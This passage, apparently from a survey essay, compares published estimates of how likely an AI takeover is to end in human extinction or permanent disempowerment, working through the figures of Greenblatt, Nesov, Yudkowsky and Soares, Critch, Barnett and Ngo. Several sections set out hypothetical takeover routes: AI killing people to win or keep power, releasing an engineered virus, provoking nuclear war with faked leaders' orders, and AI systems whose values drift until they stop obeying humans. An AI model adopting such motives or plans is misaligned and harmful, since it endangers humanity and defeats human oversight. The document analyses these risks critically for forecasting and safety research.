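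These numbers give a 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% chance that a small motive exists and is enough, which Greenblatt rounds to 70%. He also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that AI systems would care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources, which would usually overcome impatience or competition. He therefore cuts the chance of failure from 20% to 15%, which raises the 68% to about 72%. Some AI systems might also not want to expand quickly, which raises the estimate slightly more.

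That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The expected share of people who die this way is about 30%. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points, other outcomes in which a large fraction die contribute about 7, and outcomes in which a smaller fraction die contribute about 7.

### Killing people on purpose

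The argument that an AI system could keep people alive using few of its resources applies only to deaths that happen as a side effect. A system willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people would still kill them to raise its chance of winning by one in a thousand, because it would value that increase far more than those resources. Greenblatt therefore estimates deliberate killing separately.

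AI systems could want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them, as an end in itself. Humans are prominent in training data and feedback, so an AI system could end up with peculiar preferences about them, such as wanting everyone to approve of it and altering their brains to make sure they do. Someone might also threaten humanity to extract something from a party that cares about humans, and an AI system might carry out the threat. Greenblatt finds all this unlikely, partly because an AI system that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of living humans. He estimates an 8% chance that such motives cause many deaths and a 4% chance that they cause extinction.

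Killing people could also help AI systems to win or to keep power afterwards. This could cause very few deaths or kill most of the population, and weaker AI systems would probably kill more people because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. Deaths from failed takeover attempts also count. If many AI systems go rogue, it becomes more likely that at least one would benefit from, for example, starting a pandemic. But sparing people might help an AI system that needs human allies for a while. Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, these causes kill about 25% of people in expectation and have a 5% chance of killing everyone.

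Greenblatt defended these fairly low numbers in the comments by comparing an AI takeover to human coups, which typically kill a small fraction of a country's population. An obvious objection is that a coup leader wants subjects to govern and foreign buyers for the country's oil, while AI systems would need neither. Greenblatt accepted that AI systems might gain more from mass killing than human plotters do, but he still found the comparison moderately persuasive. He also pointed to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI system kills people only at the end, when it has practically won. Killing people earlier would have provoked a stronger response, and the system could gain power steadily without killing them.

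Another reader suggested that AI systems could provoke a nuclear war, which would hurt them less than it would hurt people. Greenblatt thought that a large exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, with under a billion people killed directly. The reader accepted that his information was out of date.

### Adding up the causes

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Many people die | Extinction | Expected share who die |
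|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| AI systems that want to kill people | 8% | 4% | Not given |
| Killing to win or keep power | Not given | 5%, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 25%, if industry doesn't cause extinction |

Simply adding the extinction figures gives 15 + 4 + 5 = 24%, and Greenblatt's total is about 25%. A stricter calculation would multiply the chances of escaping each cause:

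1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 22%

The difference is too small to matter, given how rough the inputs are.

For the deaths, he estimates that in the 75% of takeovers that don't end in extinction, about 35% of people die on average:

25% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

This is where "around 50%" comes from. Greenblatt doesn't explain the 35%, but one can get close to it from his other numbers. In futures without extinction, industrial growth kills about 16% of people, which is the two lots of 7 points divided by the 85% of futures in which industry doesn't kill everyone. Killing to win or keep power adds about 21%, because 20 of the 25 points for that cause come from futures with survivors. Hostile AI systems might add 3%. If the causes are independent, the share of people who die from at least one of them is

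1 − 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97 ≈ 36%

The figures are reasonably consistent with each other, but that doesn't show that the inputs are right. Greenblatt described the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and was sorry that LessWrong featured it for lack of anything better. He ran out of time to discuss in detail why AI systems would have a motive to spare people, although the result depends more on his 85% estimate for this than on any other number in the notes. One reader who followed the same reasoning couldn't put the chance that AI systems would care at all above 10 to 15%. With 15% in place of 85%, and the same 20% chance of failure, a small motive would save people from industrial growth in only 12% of takeovers.

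Greenblatt moved some way in this direction himself. In the exchange where he separated trade from kindness, he raised the probability that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity from 25% to about 35%, and gave about 25% to something effectively like extinction. He warned that the second figure depends a lot on what counts as extinction. If it refers to industrial growth alone, as the context suggests, then it replaces the 15% in the table, and the total probability of extinction given a takeover rises to

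1 − 0.75 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 32%

He did not publish a new total, and he doubts that moderate changes in these figures should alter what anybody does.

### Greenblatt's overall probability of extinction

Everything so far assumes that a takeover has happened. An overall probability of extinction also requires the probability of a takeover, which the notes don't give. In early 2026, a commenter in an online discussion of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of misaligned AI takeover at around 40%, which he thought was much higher than Amodei implied. The commenter was very probably Greenblatt, since he, like the notes, excluded power that AI systems gain through trade.

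If the 40% is his, the overall probability of extinction through a takeover is

0.40 × 25% = 10%

and the expected share of people who die because of a takeover is 0.40 × 50% = 20%. That leaves 30% for a takeover with survivors, which makes it three times as likely as one without. Using the less optimistic 32% from the comments, extinction would rise to about 13%. Neither number includes extinction from other causes, such as a war between states that still control their AI.

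### A nearly certain takeover that most people survive

Other people share Greenblatt's doubts about extinction but think a takeover is much more likely. One of them gave an estimate in response to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a LessWrong post from September 2025. The post argued that Yudkowsky and Soares had not shown that a takeover was more than 98% likely, and that their arguments were compatible with any probability from 10% to 90%.

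A commenter, almost certainly Vladimir Nesov, replied that he found the first half of the book's argument extremely convincing, and he put the chance of a takeover at 95% if superintelligence is created soon. By superintelligence he meant AI systems that are collectively better than the whole of humanity in ways beyond speed. The second half did not convince him, and he put the chance of everyone dying if a takeover happens at only 10 to 30%. Nesov had defended the same position in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025).

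| Future, if superintelligence is created soon | Working | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No AI takeover | 100 − 95 | 5% |
| AI takeover and extinction | 95 × (10 to 30%) | About 10 to 29% |
| AI takeover, with humanity permanently disempowered | 95 × (70 to 90%) | About 67 to 86% |

These figures leave out the chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive soon, so they aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 40%.

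Nesov gives 95% because he thinks companies will build superintelligence when it becomes profitable, without waiting until they understand each step. He expects the resulting AI systems to have fundamentally different goals from humanity's and to be capable enough to act on them. He allows 5% for opposing arguments, which he thinks also make some milder forms of disempowerment more likely, such as humanity ending up with a whole galaxy out of four billion.

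Nesov defines permanent disempowerment as humanity never getting more than a trivial share of the reachable universe. People could live in comfort and safety for a very long time and still be disempowered in this sense, because they would have lost nearly all the resources they could have had. Permanent disempowerment can also mean losing control over the future for good. The two would usually go together, but in theory people could own very little and still decide what to do with it.

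*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* has the fullest argument that life could be good for people left alive after an AI takeover. Humans treat farm animals badly because they benefit from it, whereas a superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no motive to keep them in harmful conditions. It would have the technology to look after them well, and would only have to give up some matter and computing power. If AI systems care about humanity even as much as we might care about octopuses, they would have little reason to limit anything except the share of these resources they gave to humans. Better technology couldn't remove the limit set by that share, because a given amount of matter supports only so much computation. People could therefore never grow into minds as powerful as the AI systems, even if they wanted to, and in the very distant future, when energy everywhere is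 running out, a small share would also run out sooner.

The author expects most of the danger of mass death to come while AI systems still lack an overwhelming advantage. This is consistent with Greenblatt's view that weaker AI systems would kill more people.

Greenblatt and the post's author differ over which futures count as survival. In a discussion under the post, its author considered a superintelligence unwilling to use even the resources needed to upload people. It could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AI systems at first pretending to be humans so that the new generation had a society to grow up in. The author would say that this kills the present population but preserves the future of humanity. Under Greenblatt's definition it would be extinction, because the new humans would not really descend from anyone now alive. Cases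 like this could explain part of the gap between a forecaster who puts extinction at 10% and one who puts it at 25%.

Nesov wrote his earlier post because he thought that a low p(doom) often hides a high probability of existential catastrophe. Suppose that AI systems leave humanity the solar system and take the remaining galaxies. Many people would not call that doom, but it fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. A p(doom) of 20% is therefore compatible with a 90 to 98% probability of existential catastrophe. Nesov's own p(doom) is 10 to 29% if "doom" means extinction, but his probability of existential catastrophe is about 95% if disempowerment counts.

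*Levels of Doom*, another LessWrong post, argues that if AI systems cared just enough to keep people alive, many of Yudkowsky's arguments for extinction would still work as arguments for disempowerment, and would be nearly as strong. Greenblatt's points about shelters and billionths are reasons to expect survivors, but they give no reason to think a takeover is less likely.

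## The view that an AI takeover would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that practically nobody would survive a takeover by superintelligent AI, so they treat takeover and extinction as nearly the same outcome. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies this danger, and Soares is its president. They make their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

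Soares means the title literally. In September 2026, after an Anthropic employee resigned over the dangers of the company's work, Soares told CNN that the warning was about "literally everyone on the planet dying, like the last human drawing the last breath", and he called this the most likely outcome.

Soares and Yudkowsky don't claim complete certainty. On a page of the book's online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, and they compare the book's title to what someone might shout at a friend who is about to drink poison. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares also limited the claim to AI built with "anything remotely like modern methods" and today's poor understanding of AI.

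"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" combines the claim that superintelligence takes over if somebody builds it with the claim that everyone dies if it takes over. If each were 95% likely, building superintelligence would carry about a 90% chance of extinction. Nesov disagrees mainly with the second claim.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considered an AI that is completely indifferent to people and other living things. It would still need energy for its projects, and living matter contains a lot of it. Soares recalled, without redoing the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there. Extra energy early on might let the AI launch its space probes sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range.

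The AI could use the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, even though the Sun has far more. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere, the Earth would freeze, and people would die even if the AI had no use for their bodies.

Another reason Soares gives is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them all while they tried to evade its surveillance.

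He doesn't expect people to survive by being useful either. The number of horses fell dramatically after cars arrived, and the horses that no longer do useful work are alive because some people like having them. On another page of the supplement, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the number would have fallen further if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. They argue that a sufficiently advanced AI could rearrange a person's atoms into something that served it better.

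The argument for extinction applies only to an AI that doesn't care about people even slightly, as Soares repeated several times under the post. He argues that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* describes this lack of concern as one of two central points, the other being that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem.

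### Why a breakdown would add little

A forecaster who thinks nearly every takeover would end in extinction has little reason to give separate numbers for takeover and extinction. For example, a 60% chance of takeover and a 97% chance of extinction given takeover imply a 58% chance of extinction. The remaining 2 points, for takeovers with survivors, are much smaller than the usual day-to-day changes in such estimates.

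Yudkowsky and Soares also think any survivors would be badly off. In their poison example, a doctor might save the drinker with a miracle cure that leaves him paralysed from the neck down, but that possibility would be no reason to drink the poison. They compare discussing ever narrower scenarios to playing philosophical games on the deck of the Titanic.

Soares was less absolute when Christiano challenged him under the 2023 post. Christiano thought a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but the chance was more like 50% than 99%. Soares replied that he hadn't thought about the question much. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans, and plausible that it would save people's brain states to sell to aliens. He wasn't highly confident in ruling out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on an asteroid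 converted into a computer.

However, he wouldn't count most of these outcomes as survival. An AI that cared about something like humans might replace them with an improved imitation, much as people who wanted to preserve a wilderness might alter it so that its animals no longer suffered. He thought it unlikely that people would simply carry on living in the solar system with primitive technology.

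The gap between him and Greenblatt is therefore only partly about what counts as death. Greenblatt also defines death broadly, but he expects some people to be alive in the ordinary sense after most takeovers.

### Whether AI systems would pay a small price

The main argument against Soares and Yudkowsky's view is that AI systems could keep people alive using about a billionth of their own resources or less. Christiano pointed out to Soares that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that societies would spend much more than that on many things, such as preserving the environment or avoiding the deaths of people they mostly don't care about.

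Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with a comparison. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence with a Dyson sphere would lose only that share by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because you ask. This shows that someone may refuse a request even when granting it would take a tiny share of what they have. But Arnault's refusal would only deny a stranger a little extra money. If the stranger would die without it and nobody else could help, many billionaires would probably pay.

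In the LessWrong discussion of the Redwood Research notes, one reader put the objection differently. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly valued people might likewise always choose another galaxy over them. Greenblatt's argument depends on an AI that would set aside a fixed share of its resources for people however rich it was. Another reader thought a superintelligence was unlikely to be like that, because such insensitivity to scale would badly damage its other abilities.

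If tiny motives matter, harmful ones might too. An AI could have an equally weak wish to make the Earth beautiful or to maximise obedience to the law, and either might lead it to kill everyone.

The reader who gave AI systems only a 10 to 15% chance of caring even a little, in a comment on the Redwood Research blog, broke that figure down as follows:

| Why AI systems might spare people | Probability | The reader's main doubt |
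|---|---|---|
| Preferences left over from training | 1% | If developers had managed to instil real concern for people, there would probably have been no takeover |
| Acausal trade with humans in other branches of history | 1% | Humans would have survived in too few branches to offer much |
| Trade with aliens | 5 to 10% | The aliens would have to mind the loss of humans in particular, even if a trillion happy beings lived elsewhere |

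These add up to 7 to 12%, a little below the reader's total, so they are clearly rough.

The reader illustrated the first row with an imaginary AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as much value as 8 million stars, so it would gladly give up the solar system to avoid it. But there are about four billion reachable galaxies, and if each has a hundred billion stars, then 8 million stars make up only

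8 × 10⁶ / (4 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹) = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

of the total. If sheltering people delayed the AI's expansion enough to lose it a billionth of the stars, it would be giving up 50,000 times more than it thought their lives were worth, and it would let them die. Greenblatt thinks the loss would be well under a billionth, but it would have to be far smaller still to save them. The reader's example therefore supports the objection about peaches.

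Another reader thought that nobody should put the probability of AI kindness above about 25%, and would have put survival through trade below 1% if not for doubts about their own reasoning. Trade might not keep people alive, because some aliens might prefer a pristine copy of humanity in storage to a living population stunted by poor conditions, and an AI could sell stored copies to a wider range of buyers. Greenblatt found it surprising that the highest bidder would want something nearly as bad for people as death.

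There is little evidence for any of these claims about motives. Humans are the only example of intelligent agents who sometimes protect weaker ones even when doing so harms their own interests, and one reader called the comparison generalising from a single case. Language models often behave kindly, but nobody has been able to observe whether they would stay kind once they could take over. Christiano could see an argument for putting the chance that AI systems care a bit as low as 50%, but not 10%. The Argument's reviewer accepted in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that a superintelligence with its own long-term goals would be fatal unless it specifically wanted people to live. Even after reading the book, the reviewer was uncertain whether developers could make it want that.

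### Killing people in order to win

An AI might also kill people to keep them from stopping it. One reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems. Once it had enough robots to do without human workers, it could release an engineered virus, which would make the rest of its plan much simpler. The reader could imagine people surviving only if a single AI became so powerful so quickly that it could safely ignore them.

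Soares thinks one AI could gain a decisive advantage early enough to keep any fight over resources short, which would weaken the military reasons for killing people. The main remaining reason would be to stop them from building a rival AI, but a commenter under his post argued that guarding every human with several superintelligent AIs would use very few resources. Human survival in a fast takeover would therefore depend mostly on the AI's motives. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems, since a lead of a few days could win one of them a much larger share of everything. Slower progress would make such conflict more likely, but it would also give people more time to prevent a takeover.

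The reader who raised nuclear war with Greenblatt saw it as a readily available way for an AI to take over, and one that would kill most people. An AI could break into military software or, perhaps more easily, fake messages from a country's leaders to provoke a launch. It would then rebuild with whatever robots, power sources and factories were left. If several AI systems had different goals, each would have a reason to try this before the others did.

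Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive. This isolation makes a direct break-in harder, but a faked order would work by deceiving people. The reader admitted not knowing whether the AI's own robots would survive the effects of the explosions. The death toll is a bigger problem for the argument, because Greenblatt estimates that less than a quarter of humanity would die, which would not amount to a mass death.

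Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, had similar doubts about engineered viruses. He compared making one to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. He noted that designs for chemical weapons are freely available online, yet the weapons are rare because governments control the supply chains. Soares said he was worried about an AI that could "start from almost nothing" and develop its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced. Xing called such appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence handwaving, and Khlaaf objected that scientific claims must be possible to disprove.

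Xing and Khlaaf's objections are more about whether a takeover would succeed than how deadly it would be, because AI systems that already governed the world would also control the laboratories and supply chains. A reader who agrees with both should therefore lower the probability of takeover a good deal, and the probability of extinction given takeover much less.

AI systems would also lack some of the reasons human plotters have for sparing people, which weakens Greenblatt's comparison with coups. One reader noted that even a regime funded by minerals has to worry that a massacre will bring sanctions. Coups are decent evidence that a group can seize power without many deaths, but weak evidence of how AI systems would treat people who were no longer useful to them.

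### John Clark Levin's two peaks

John Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt's notes in 2026, expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gave these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept alive as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills less than 1% of people | 63% |

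He then said that this comes out at about 89% expected deaths given a takeover. The three probabilities in the table are not conditional on a takeover, so they also cover futures in which people keep superintelligence under control or it is well aligned. These futures presumably make up most of the 63%.

Levin didn't show how he got from the table to 89%, but the number fits a simple calculation. Suppose that the first two rows are all takeovers, the third contains none, and half of humanity dies on average in the second:

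(29 × 100% + 8 × 50%) / (29 + 8) = 33 / 37 ≈ 89%

If this is what he did, he assumed that no takeover leaves nearly everyone alive. If 10 of the 63 points were takeovers that left nearly everyone alive, the result would be 33 / 47, or about 70%. So the 89% depends heavily on what he thinks is in the third row, which he didn't divide up.

Levin regards his estimate as arithmetically closer to the view of Soares and Yudkowsky, but geometrically closer to Greenblatt's. This makes sense if one compares the share of people expected to survive a takeover, which is 11% for Levin and 50% for Greenblatt. Greenblatt's figure is 39 points higher than Levin's, but less than five times as large. An estimate of 1% would be only 10 points lower than Levin's, but smaller by a factor of 11.

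His main argument for the two peaks is that people would fight back rather than let AI-run industry boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about people to choose a nonlethal takeover, but not enough to avoid killing billions afterwards.

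He adds that societies can limit the damage until their defences fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until too many patients arrive, and an army can protect civilians from genocide until it loses. He also compares takeovers to plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few kill around half the passengers, because that happens only within a narrow range of speeds and angles.

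Levin admits the crash comparison is loose. A planet is less uniform than an aircraft cabin, and the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people without killing the rest. The argument about resistance is stronger, but it depends on people noticing the danger while they can still act. AI systems that had gradually come to run the armies and police might never face a serious revolt. If they did, they could disarm the rebels without killing everyone, as occupying armies have often done.

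Levin's last argument is that when today's AI systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. A rogue superintelligence might therefore not calculate how many galaxies it would lose by sparing people, and could kill them even if that harmed its own interests. This is a good objection to the argument that sparing people would take few resources, which assumes a fairly rational AI, and it is based on the behaviour of real systems. But those systems are much weaker than the one Levin has in mind, and an unstable AI might be worse at taking over.

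### Species that met a more capable one

Nobody has observed an AI takeover, but many species have lived alongside a newly arrived and much more capable one. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff gathered estimates of how often such species die out. The estimates cover large animals that vanished soon after humans reached their territory, mammals that human activity may eventually wipe out, and island birds that invasive mammals destroyed. They range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%.

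This is roughly comparable to the probability of extinction given a takeover, because the more capable species has already arrived. Even the highest estimate is well below what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But an average over many species may be a poor guide to what would happen to humans. Rats do well around people, while many large, slow-breeding animals died out. Every other human species has also died out, some not long after ours arrived, though researchers still debate why. If humans would be to AI what those species were to us, the 6.7% is too low. Freitas-Groff also warns that biological extinctions may have different causes from extinctions brought about by an AI.

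He used several other reference classes, including past inventions, product defects and the power of governments and corporations. Across all of them, his average estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on the method. His average estimates of the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control ranged from about 16% to 26%. Because the first range is a probability and the second is a share, dividing one by the other wouldn't give the chance of extinction after a takeover. He still concluded that the expected degree of AI control far exceeds the odds of extinction, which is a reason to estimate the two separately. He also noted that the more weight people give to what humans have done to other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

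## How much of the risk lies outside an AI takeover

AI could permanently ruin humanity's future without taking over. In Christiano's 2023 breakdown, such outcomes account for 24 of the 46 percentage points of risk. In other researchers' breakdowns, they make up anywhere from about a fifth to three quarters of the risk. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a takeover, since in some of their scenarios people willingly hand control of the world to AI systems.

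### Andrew Critch: an economy that stops serving people

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who researches AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, and runs a healthcare start-up, has published one of the highest estimates. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) estimated an 80% chance that developers would build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, before the end of 2029. In the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he put the chance that humanity won't survive the development of AI at about 85%.

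| Path | Probability | When extinction becomes inevitable | When the last people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | Before 2030 for 28 of the 35 points | Before 2040 for those 28 |
| People keep control at first, then gradually cede the Earth to AGI | 50% | Between 2030 and 2040 for 40 of the 50 points | Between 2040 and 2050 for those 40 |
| Humanity survives | 15% | | |

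In a later comment he described this as an 85% chance that everyone is dead by 2050. The essay gives dates for only 68 of those 85 points (28 + 40), so a few of the other 17 might be for extinctions that finish later.

Critch's figures can be added because he counts each extinction once, under whatever started it. If people lose control of an AI system and its factories then poison the air, he puts those deaths in the 35%. The 50% therefore applies only to the 65% of futures in which nobody loses control in that way, and the conditional probability is much higher than it looks:

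P(extinction | no early loss of control) = 50 / 65 ≈ 77%

He calls the second path industrial dehumanization. Companies would automate mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, which together could eventually maintain and expand themselves with no human workers or customers. Health care, farming, education and entertainment would get a shrinking share of the economy because they serve people, not machines. People would die of pollution, a lack of resources, war or some combination of these.

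Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate this, and to gain power from it until they die too. He calls their attitude successionism, the acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some successionists might only care about their own goals or their own group. Others might think humanity deserves to disappear, or see AI systems as its children. Making AI obedient wouldn't help, because the systems could obey owners who don't care whether humanity survives.

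From talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. That may be true, but it is little evidence of whether such people would prevail over everyone else. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. The commenter thought the harder part would be agreeing that extinction was coming and which policies would stop it. AI could help with both, and a gradual decline would leave years to use it.

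Another reader doubted that the decline would be slow enough for industry to be the cause of death. The reader thought somebody would probably use such advanced technology to kill everyone much sooner, deliberately or by accident. Critch agreed that if everyone is dead by 2035, loss of control is the more likely cause. His industrial path mostly concerns extinctions that take until the 2040s.

The argument doesn't depend on successionists. According to a comment on *Varieties of Doom*, another LessWrong post, societies came to value ordinary people because armies and economies needed them, and full automation would reverse that incentive. If so, even leaders with no wish to replace humanity might neglect it, because leaders who spent less on people would outcompete those who spent more.

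Another reader thought that machines would scale up so fast that anything made for humans would soon be tiny by comparison, and that people would therefore survive only if the machines chose to share their gains. On that view, the second path also depends on what AI systems want, so Critch's two paths are less separate than they appear in his table.

### Matthew Barnett: a handover that people agree to

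Colbourn (2023), in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, asked what people with low estimates expect to happen instead. Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, replied that his probability of "doom" is in the single digits if the word means that AI systems suddenly take over without our consent and quickly kill everyone. His probability of extinction or disempowerment from any cause is higher, especially over very long periods, but he gave no figure for it.

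In the future he found most likely, AI improves without sudden jumps, so researchers know roughly what it can do. Governments regulate it before it becomes dangerous, and companies spend billions of dollars on safety. Training mostly produces friendly systems because being good is usually simpler than lying. Competition then pushes people to automate nearly every job, including management, which gives AI systems effective control of the world. Wages fall to almost nothing, but a large welfare state supports people who own no capital, and the vast majority are materially better off than people were in 2023.

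A month earlier, in a passage Colbourn quotes, Barnett described how a similar future could end badly. AI's share of economic output rises from 10% to about 100% within one to ten years. Humans retire and hold power only in name. At first almost all the AI systems are happy to work for them, but the systems' values drift, partly through something like cultural evolution, until they decide to stop listening to humans. Humans are then disempowered or go extinct, perhaps within years or decades, even though nobody was deceived and alignment was nearly perfect at the start.

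Barnett called this somewhat likely but put it below 50%. He was optimistic mainly because honest AI systems could predict the drift and advise people on how to prevent it. But he noted that there might be no remedy, or that people might find one too late, ignore the advice, or be unable to coordinate on it.

Whether this is a takeover depends on the definition. Barnett's single-digit figure excludes it because the handover is gradual and people consent to it. It would count under Christiano's definition, since AI systems that no longer care much about helping people end up governing the world. Much of Critch's 50% might also count under a strict reading of that definition, because only machines are left at the end.

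### A blogger's 2.6% and 8%

A much lower estimate comes from a blogger who wrote a long rebuttal of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger gives 2.6% to misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and maybe 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. The 2.6% is the product of five steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have gone wrong:

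| What has to go wrong | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods fail too | 30% | 8.1% |
| No near miss leads people to shut AI down | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

On the second step, the blogger argues that today's models are mostly friendly and that their written reasoning shows no plans to take over. On the third, researchers can repeat experiments on a model, look inside it and use weaker AI systems to help. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods that work on a weak system may fail on one far more capable than its makers, and that nobody can test this in advance.

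The fourth step assumes that AI would try something terrible before it was strong enough to succeed, and that governments would respond as they did to nuclear power after Chernobyl. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any such warning to come from a much less capable system, so people might not connect it with superintelligence. Until January, the blogger put the last step at 70%, for a total of about 2.3%.

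The two alignment steps affect the total most. If each were 50% instead of 30%, the total would be 7.2%, nearly three times as high. Carlsmith's warning that a long chain of steps tends to lower the total also applies here.

The blogger doesn't explain how they arrived at the 8%. For someone optimistic about alignment, it would plausibly be larger than the takeover figure, because an AI that reliably obeys is also more useful to a dictator or a terrorist. If the two figures don't overlap, about 75% of the blogger's risk (8 out of 10.6) lies outside a misaligned takeover, compared with 59% of Critch's (50 out of 85). Critch still thinks a catastrophe outside a misaligned takeover is about six times as likely as the blogger does.

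In 2023 a professional forecaster who was also co-chief executive of the research organisation Rethink Priorities divided the risk more evenly between takeover and other outcomes. For the year 2100, the forecaster gave a 9% chance to a rogue AI controlling the world and 1% to one having wiped out humanity. An AI-enabled human dictatorship got 4%, and extinction from any other cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, got 2%. Another 6% went to futures that are good for humans but contain some other moral disaster, such as widespread abuse of digital minds. The risk outside a takeover totals 6%, or 12% if that last category counts, compared with 10% for takeover. The forecaster gave 73% to a world broadly like today's and 5% to a really great future.

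### Richard Ngo: a world that is hard to derail

In a reply under Christiano's 2023 post, someone who appears to be Richard Ngo attributes most of the risk to takeover. According to the podcast Manifold, Ngo is an independent researcher who used to forecast the capabilities and risks of advanced AI on OpenAI's governance team.

In his reply, Ngo considers whether people will solve alignment before AI systems take over the world. If one of these happens, he gives a 60% chance that alignment comes first and a 40% chance of takeover. He also gives a 10% chance that misuse, such as AI-designed weapons, is existentially bad. He leaves 33% unassigned for futures that don't fit his categories very well.

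He gives the results without the working, but one can reproduce them by removing the unassigned share first and the misuse second:

| Future | Working | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fits none of the categories | Ngo's figure | 33% |
| Existential catastrophe through misuse | 67% × 10% | 6.7% |
| AI takeover | 67% × 90% × 40% | 24.1% |
| Fine | 67% × 90% × 60% | 36.2% |

His estimates for takeover and misuse add up to 30.8%, which matches his 31% estimate for doom. About 22% of that doom risk lies outside a takeover, compared with 52% of Christiano's.

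Ngo also thinks that many humans live pretty reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers he imagines, so he puts the chance of everyone dying at 15 to 20%. Half of the 24.1% takeover risk is about 12%. Adding all of the misuse risk gives 19%, and adding half of it gives 15%, so his range fits if misuse catastrophes usually kill everyone.

Ngo describes the 33% as Knightian uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight distinguished chances that people can calculate from cases in which they have no valid basis for classifying what might happen. He allowed that people can still make estimates in those cases, so putting a number on such uncertainty is less contradictory than it sounds. The 33% is best read as Ngo's estimate of the chance that his list of outcomes will turn out to be inadequate.

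About a third of futures fall outside Ngo's categories, which makes his total hard to compare with anyone else's. Among the futures that fit his categories, the probability of doom is 30.8 / 67 = 46%, the same as Christiano's total. If every unassigned future were bad, Ngo's probability of doom would be 64%, and if none were, it would stay at 31%. The unassigned third might include some of what Christiano calls other lasting damage, such as people driving themselves crazy. If half of that third were permanently bad, Ngo's risk outside takeover would be about 23%, almost equal to Christiano's 24%.

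Still, Ngo says he and Christiano really differ on existential risk without takeover. He is more sceptical of it because he thinks the world is very robust and that derailing it would take active effort. He thought the similarity of their other numbers mostly showed how little such explicit probabilities convey.

### Whether a world that controls its AI can still fail for good

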